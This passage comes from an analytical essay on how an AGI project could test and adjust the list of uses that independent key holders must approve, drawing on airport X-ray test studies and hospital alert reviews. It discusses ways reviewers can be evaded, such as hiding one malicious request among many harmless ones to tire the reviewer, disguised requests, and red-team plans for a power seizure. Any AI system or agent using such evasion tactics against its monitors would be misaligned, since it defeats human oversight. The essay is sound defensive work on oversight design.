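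Amended requests are evidence of useful review that the approval rate doesn't measure. If a key holder asks why the deputy minister's attack-writing model needs an internet connection, and the deputy minister's team removes it, the records will show an approval even though the review made the use safer. A year without any amendments would be a bad sign. But offices could start adding things to their requests just to have something to remove, and key holders who knew that amendments were being counted could ask for trivial changes. Withdrawn requests are harder to interpret, because an office may have had second thoughts or may have tired of waiting.

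Disagreement between key holders is informative only if each records an answer before seeing anyone else's. If two key holders on the middle list decide independently, and each refuses 80 per cent of dangerous requests and mistakenly refuses 2 per cent of harmless ones, they will disagree about roughly nine of the 204 requests in an average month. Several months with no disagreement would suggest that one is copying the other or that both approve everything.

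But two people who refused the same number of requests at random would disagree even more often, about 14 times a month. The careful pair stand out because they would both refuse the same request about 2.6 times a month, compared with about once every four months for the random pair. These counts can't reveal a disguised request that fools both people, because the records will show it as agreement.

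### Planted tests at airports

A planted request avoids that problem, because the person who wrote it knows the right answer. Airports have long tested their security staff this way. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. It typically does this for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. The tests also make threats less rare, so screeners should be less likely to overlook them.

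In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from lucky ones. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, reached 0.7 after roughly 100 tests per screener, which is enough for a first indication. If a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average.

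A key holder would take far longer to see 100 planted requests. If 3 per cent of her 204 monthly requests were planted, she would see about six a month and need 16 months.

The researchers then compared TIP scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. A TIP score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding the item. This is useful support for planted tests, because an earlier study had found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another. But screeners caught only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower share than of the fictional ones. Planted tests are therefore better for comparing people, or tracking one group over time, than for measuring how many real threats get through.

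Part of the reason may be that some fictional items look wrong. A bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle in a tray where everything else lies flat. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) report such flaws in about one image in six, although Buser and colleagues cite the same earlier ratings as showing a third. When 83 screeners searched 600 of these images, items at odd angles were slightly easier to spot. Without those items, the airport's miss rate would have risen from 11.7 to an estimated 12.8 per cent.

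Familiarity may matter more. The airport in Buser's study replaced at least a tenth of its images each year, but scores rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. As more people scored close to the maximum, the tests also became less useful for telling them apart. The number needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last.

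Convincing written requests would be harder to produce than X-ray images. Each would need a real office behind it, a plausible history and someone to answer if a key holder phoned with questions. The project would also have to stop the system from carrying out any planted request that the key holders approved. A key holder could score 100 per cent by refusing everything, so the testers would also need to plant some harmless requests that looked alarming.

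Planted requests can show whether a key holder recognises a danger, but they reveal little about whether she would refuse her head of government. If she suspects a test, she can refuse without risk to herself, since nobody will be angry once the testers reveal it.

### What 50 planted requests can establish

Suppose the key holders catch 40 of 50 planted requests. The estimated detection rate is 80 per cent. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for a share d measured with n tests is

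1.96 × √[d(1 − d)/n]

which here is about 11 percentage points, so the true rate for requests of that kind probably lies between 69 and 91 per cent. Halving the margin would take 200 tests.

This is precise enough for some decisions. In the invented example, the broad list did better than the middle one only if detection at full load stayed above 64 per cent. Catching 40 of 50 planted requests at that load would favour the broad list, if they were as hard to spot as real ones. If they were easier to spot and this inflated the rate by ten points, the plausible range would be about 59 to 81 per cent. That range includes 64 per cent, so the tests would no longer settle the choice.

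The total can also hide a serious weakness. If five key holders took ten tests each, a score of 40 out of 50 could mean that four of them caught all ten and the fifth caught none. A leader who knew this and could choose which key holder saw a request could send improper requests to the fifth. The project should therefore score each key holder separately, although ten tests are too few to tell a mediocre key holder from an unlucky one.

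### Looking for dangerous uses outside the list

The tests described so far cover only requests that reach the key holders. To find out whether the list is too narrow, someone has to check the uses it leaves out, and random sampling is a weak way to do that.

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen uses from outside the list and find no abuse. If a share u of all such uses were abusive, the chance of 1,000 clean results would be

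(1 − u)¹⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5 per cent when u is about 0.003, so the reviewers can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about three uses in 1,000 are abusive. The middle list leaves 9,796 uses uncovered each month, so the clean sample is compatible with about 29 abusive ones, although the example assumes only five dangerous requests in total.

In fact one of the 9,796 uses is dangerous, and a sample of 1,000 has about a one-in-ten chance of including it. To have a 95 per cent chance, the reviewers would need to read 95 per cent of the uses, or more than 9,300. They would also have to recognise the abuse, and if they recognised only four cases in five, the upper limit would rise from 29 to about 37. Even if they read every request, they could miss a plot spread over many ordinary ones.

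In an adversarial exercise, the project gives a team the list and a copy of the system on isolated computers, then asks the team to plan a seizure of power that uses nothing on the list. One convincing plan proves that the list has a gap, which could exist even after 1,000 clean samples. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the team may have lacked the time, skill or inside knowledge of a real plotter. The exercises are also dangerous, because a successful one produces a workable plan for a coup. An institution outside the executive should hold the reports, and the leader's office should not choose the team.

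Airports use covert tests alongside TIP because TIP assesses only how well someone reads an X-ray image, whereas a tester carrying a hidden knife also checks the bag searches and pat-downs. Testers at an AGI project could likewise submit a realistic request through a junior official in another department, to see whether anyone discovers which minister is behind it.

Incident reviews provide evidence from real cases. After any misuse or near miss, investigators could trace the requests that led to it and establish whether each one fell outside the list, went through under an exemption, or had the key holders' approval. Each case needs a different remedy. For example, adding a trigger to the list would not help if the key holders had already seen the danger and approved the request. However, there will be few incidents to review, and the most successful plots may never be discovered.

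### How hospitals find faulty and useless alerts

Hospital staff notice much sooner when alerts appear too often than when they stop appearing. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. A software upgrade there produced about 860,000 unwanted alerts, including a suggestion that a two-month-old boy have a mammogram, and users reported the problem immediately.

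The silent failures lasted for years. One alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug. In November 2009 the drug's code number changed, and the alert stopped working for anyone who started the drug after that. Nobody noticed until February 2013, when one of the researchers tried to demonstrate the alert and it didn't appear. Another alert, for lead tests in two-year-olds, stopped because somebody had added conditions about gender and smoking, apparently by accident. Wright and colleagues estimate that about 177,000 of these alerts failed to appear over 850 days. The number of children affected was probably much lower, because one visit could produce several alerts. The study did not measure whether any children were harmed.

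A trigger could fail in the same way. If it names a ministry's cyber unit and the ministry renames the unit, the unit's requests may stop reaching the key holders, who would see only that they were receiving fewer requests.

Hospitals can find alerts that have gone silent by charting how often each one appears. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, did this for 226 alerts at a hospital in Oregon over five years. An expert picked out 21 odd patterns. Four were faults that nobody had noticed, eight had innocent explanations and nine remained unexplained. One alert had gone silent because the department it was tied to had closed. Software could find almost all the patterns the expert picked out, but 44 of the 62 charts it flagged had not seemed odd to the expert. An AGI project could add a simpler check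 by sending a known test request through every trigger each week and intercepting it before it reached a key holder.

Finding alerts that work as designed but waste people's time takes more judgement. Vanderbilt University Medical Center had 419 alerts that appeared about 488,000 times a week in total and interrupted somebody about 43,000 of those times. McCoy, Russo and colleagues describe a ten-step review in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*. Volunteers looked up why an alert existed, read a random sample of the cases in which it had appeared, wrote to the people who saw it most and checked the medical evidence before proposing a change. In two three-month rounds, they reviewed 84 alerts and cut weekly appearances by about 75,000, or 15 per cent.

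The Mayo Clinic recorded 3.7 million interrupting alerts in the first half of 2023. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) found that 11 of about 1,500 kinds of alert produced nearly half of all overrides in the clinic's hospitals, so a panel of more than 30 specialists could concentrate on those. If triggers follow the same pattern, a project could reduce the burden on its key holders by narrowing two or three triggers instead of shortening the whole list.

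These programmes measured the number of alerts far better than the harm to patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that 10 of 13 randomised trials of alerts and 48 of 56 other studies did not report what happened to patients. So a hospital that retires an alert seldom knows whether it had been preventing injuries. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital that surveyed its doctors about 35 kinds of alert and then removed two that its safety staff judged it could omit with minimal risk. Users know which alerts annoy them, but at an AGI project the leader's office might be the user most annoyed by the approval requirements.

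Large hospitals can sometimes check drug alerts against patient outcomes. *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* tested warnings that certain drugs interact with a family of blood thinners, and found that none of those drugs was associated with significantly more bleeding or clotting than the hospitals' usual level. Doctors may have been watching those patients more closely, so this does not prove the combinations are harmless. An AGI project could not run even this test, because there would be too few attempted coups for a meaningful comparison.

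### Rules for changing the list

A project that learns its list is wrong needs a way to change it that a leader cannot exploit. One useful rule would limit the number of requests each key holder may receive in a month. The project could start with a guess, such as 250, and lower it if key holders began missing more planted test requests before reaching that number. But the tests would reveal only large drops in detection. With 50 test requests at each of two monthly workloads, the detection rates would have to differ by more than about 16 percentage points to stand out from chance.

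A limit delays any requests above it. They have to wait because, if they went ahead unreviewed, a plotter could submit 250 harmless requests and then the dangerous one. Even below the limit, people may try to tire the key holders. Turan simulated an attacker who hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When a guard sent 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attacker a 40 per cent chance of success. When it sent 26 per cent, the attacker always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions, but by 250 the two policies did equally badly. A separate allowance for each office would help, since an office that flooded the key holders would then mainly delay its own requests.

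Adding a trigger should be easier than removing one, because a leader who wants power will usually want fewer triggers. For example, one key holder might be able to add a trigger, while removing one would need the consent of several bodies. One objection is that such a list will grow until it fails. Suppose the middle list gains one trigger a month, and each new trigger adds 20 harmless requests a month. After five years the key holder has about 1,400 requests a month, and her detection rate has fallen to 60 per cent on the earlier straight-line assumption. Even if the new triggers cover the fifth dangerous request, she stops three a month, fewer than the 3.2 she stopped at the start.

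Hospital alerts show how hard it can be to undo such growth. Mayo's staff had been overriding eight alerts most often and at a steady rate. Four of these existed mainly to satisfy regulations, so the panel could not simply retire them.

The objection is strong enough to rule out letting one person add triggers permanently. Instead, a trigger added by one key holder could lapse after 90 days unless a larger majority confirmed it. Because of the load limit, that majority would have to find more key holders or narrow another trigger to make room. A leader's allies could abuse this rule by filling the list with trivial triggers and then arguing that an important one must be removed, so the most serious triggers should never be narrowed or removed to make room for others.

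Before removing a trigger from the list, the project could spend three months letting through the requests it would have stopped, and logging them for an independent reviewer to read. Before enforcing a new trigger, the project could log matching requests for a week or two to learn how many it would stop. A dangerous use might go ahead during either trial.

Exemptions should expire automatically. Kassakian's hospital switched off its flu-vaccine alerts by hand after each winter, and for two winters nobody remembered to switch one of them back on. An end date would restore the safer setting by default. It would also give the key holders more work. Forty three-month exemptions would add about 13 renewals a month, and renewals easily become routine. An exemption could also lapse on a public holiday and leave poison-control doctors without answers, so offices would need a warning some weeks ahead.

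Finally, some requests are too urgent to wait for several approvals. If hackers are shutting down the power grid, one key holder from outside the leader's office could approve a defensive operation at once, and the others could review it within 48 hours and stop it if they disagreed. Without this emergency route, the first disaster that the list made worse would give officials a good argument for abolishing it. But a leader can falsely declare an emergency, and 48 hours may be enough to take over an army. The route should exclude uses that nobody could reverse in that time, such as releasing a model without guardrails or giving a large autonomous force new objectives. For those uses, the project would have to pay key holders to be on call day and night.
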